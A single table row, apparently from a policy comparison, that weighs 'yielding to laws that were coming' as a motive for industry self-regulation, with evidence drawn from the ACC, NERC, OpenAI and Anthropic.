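| Yielding to laws that were coming | Inferred from the ACC's change of position in 2003 | Inferred for 1997; contradicted by NERC's persistence after 2000 | Inferred for OpenAI in 2026; contradicted by Anthropic's early support for state laws |
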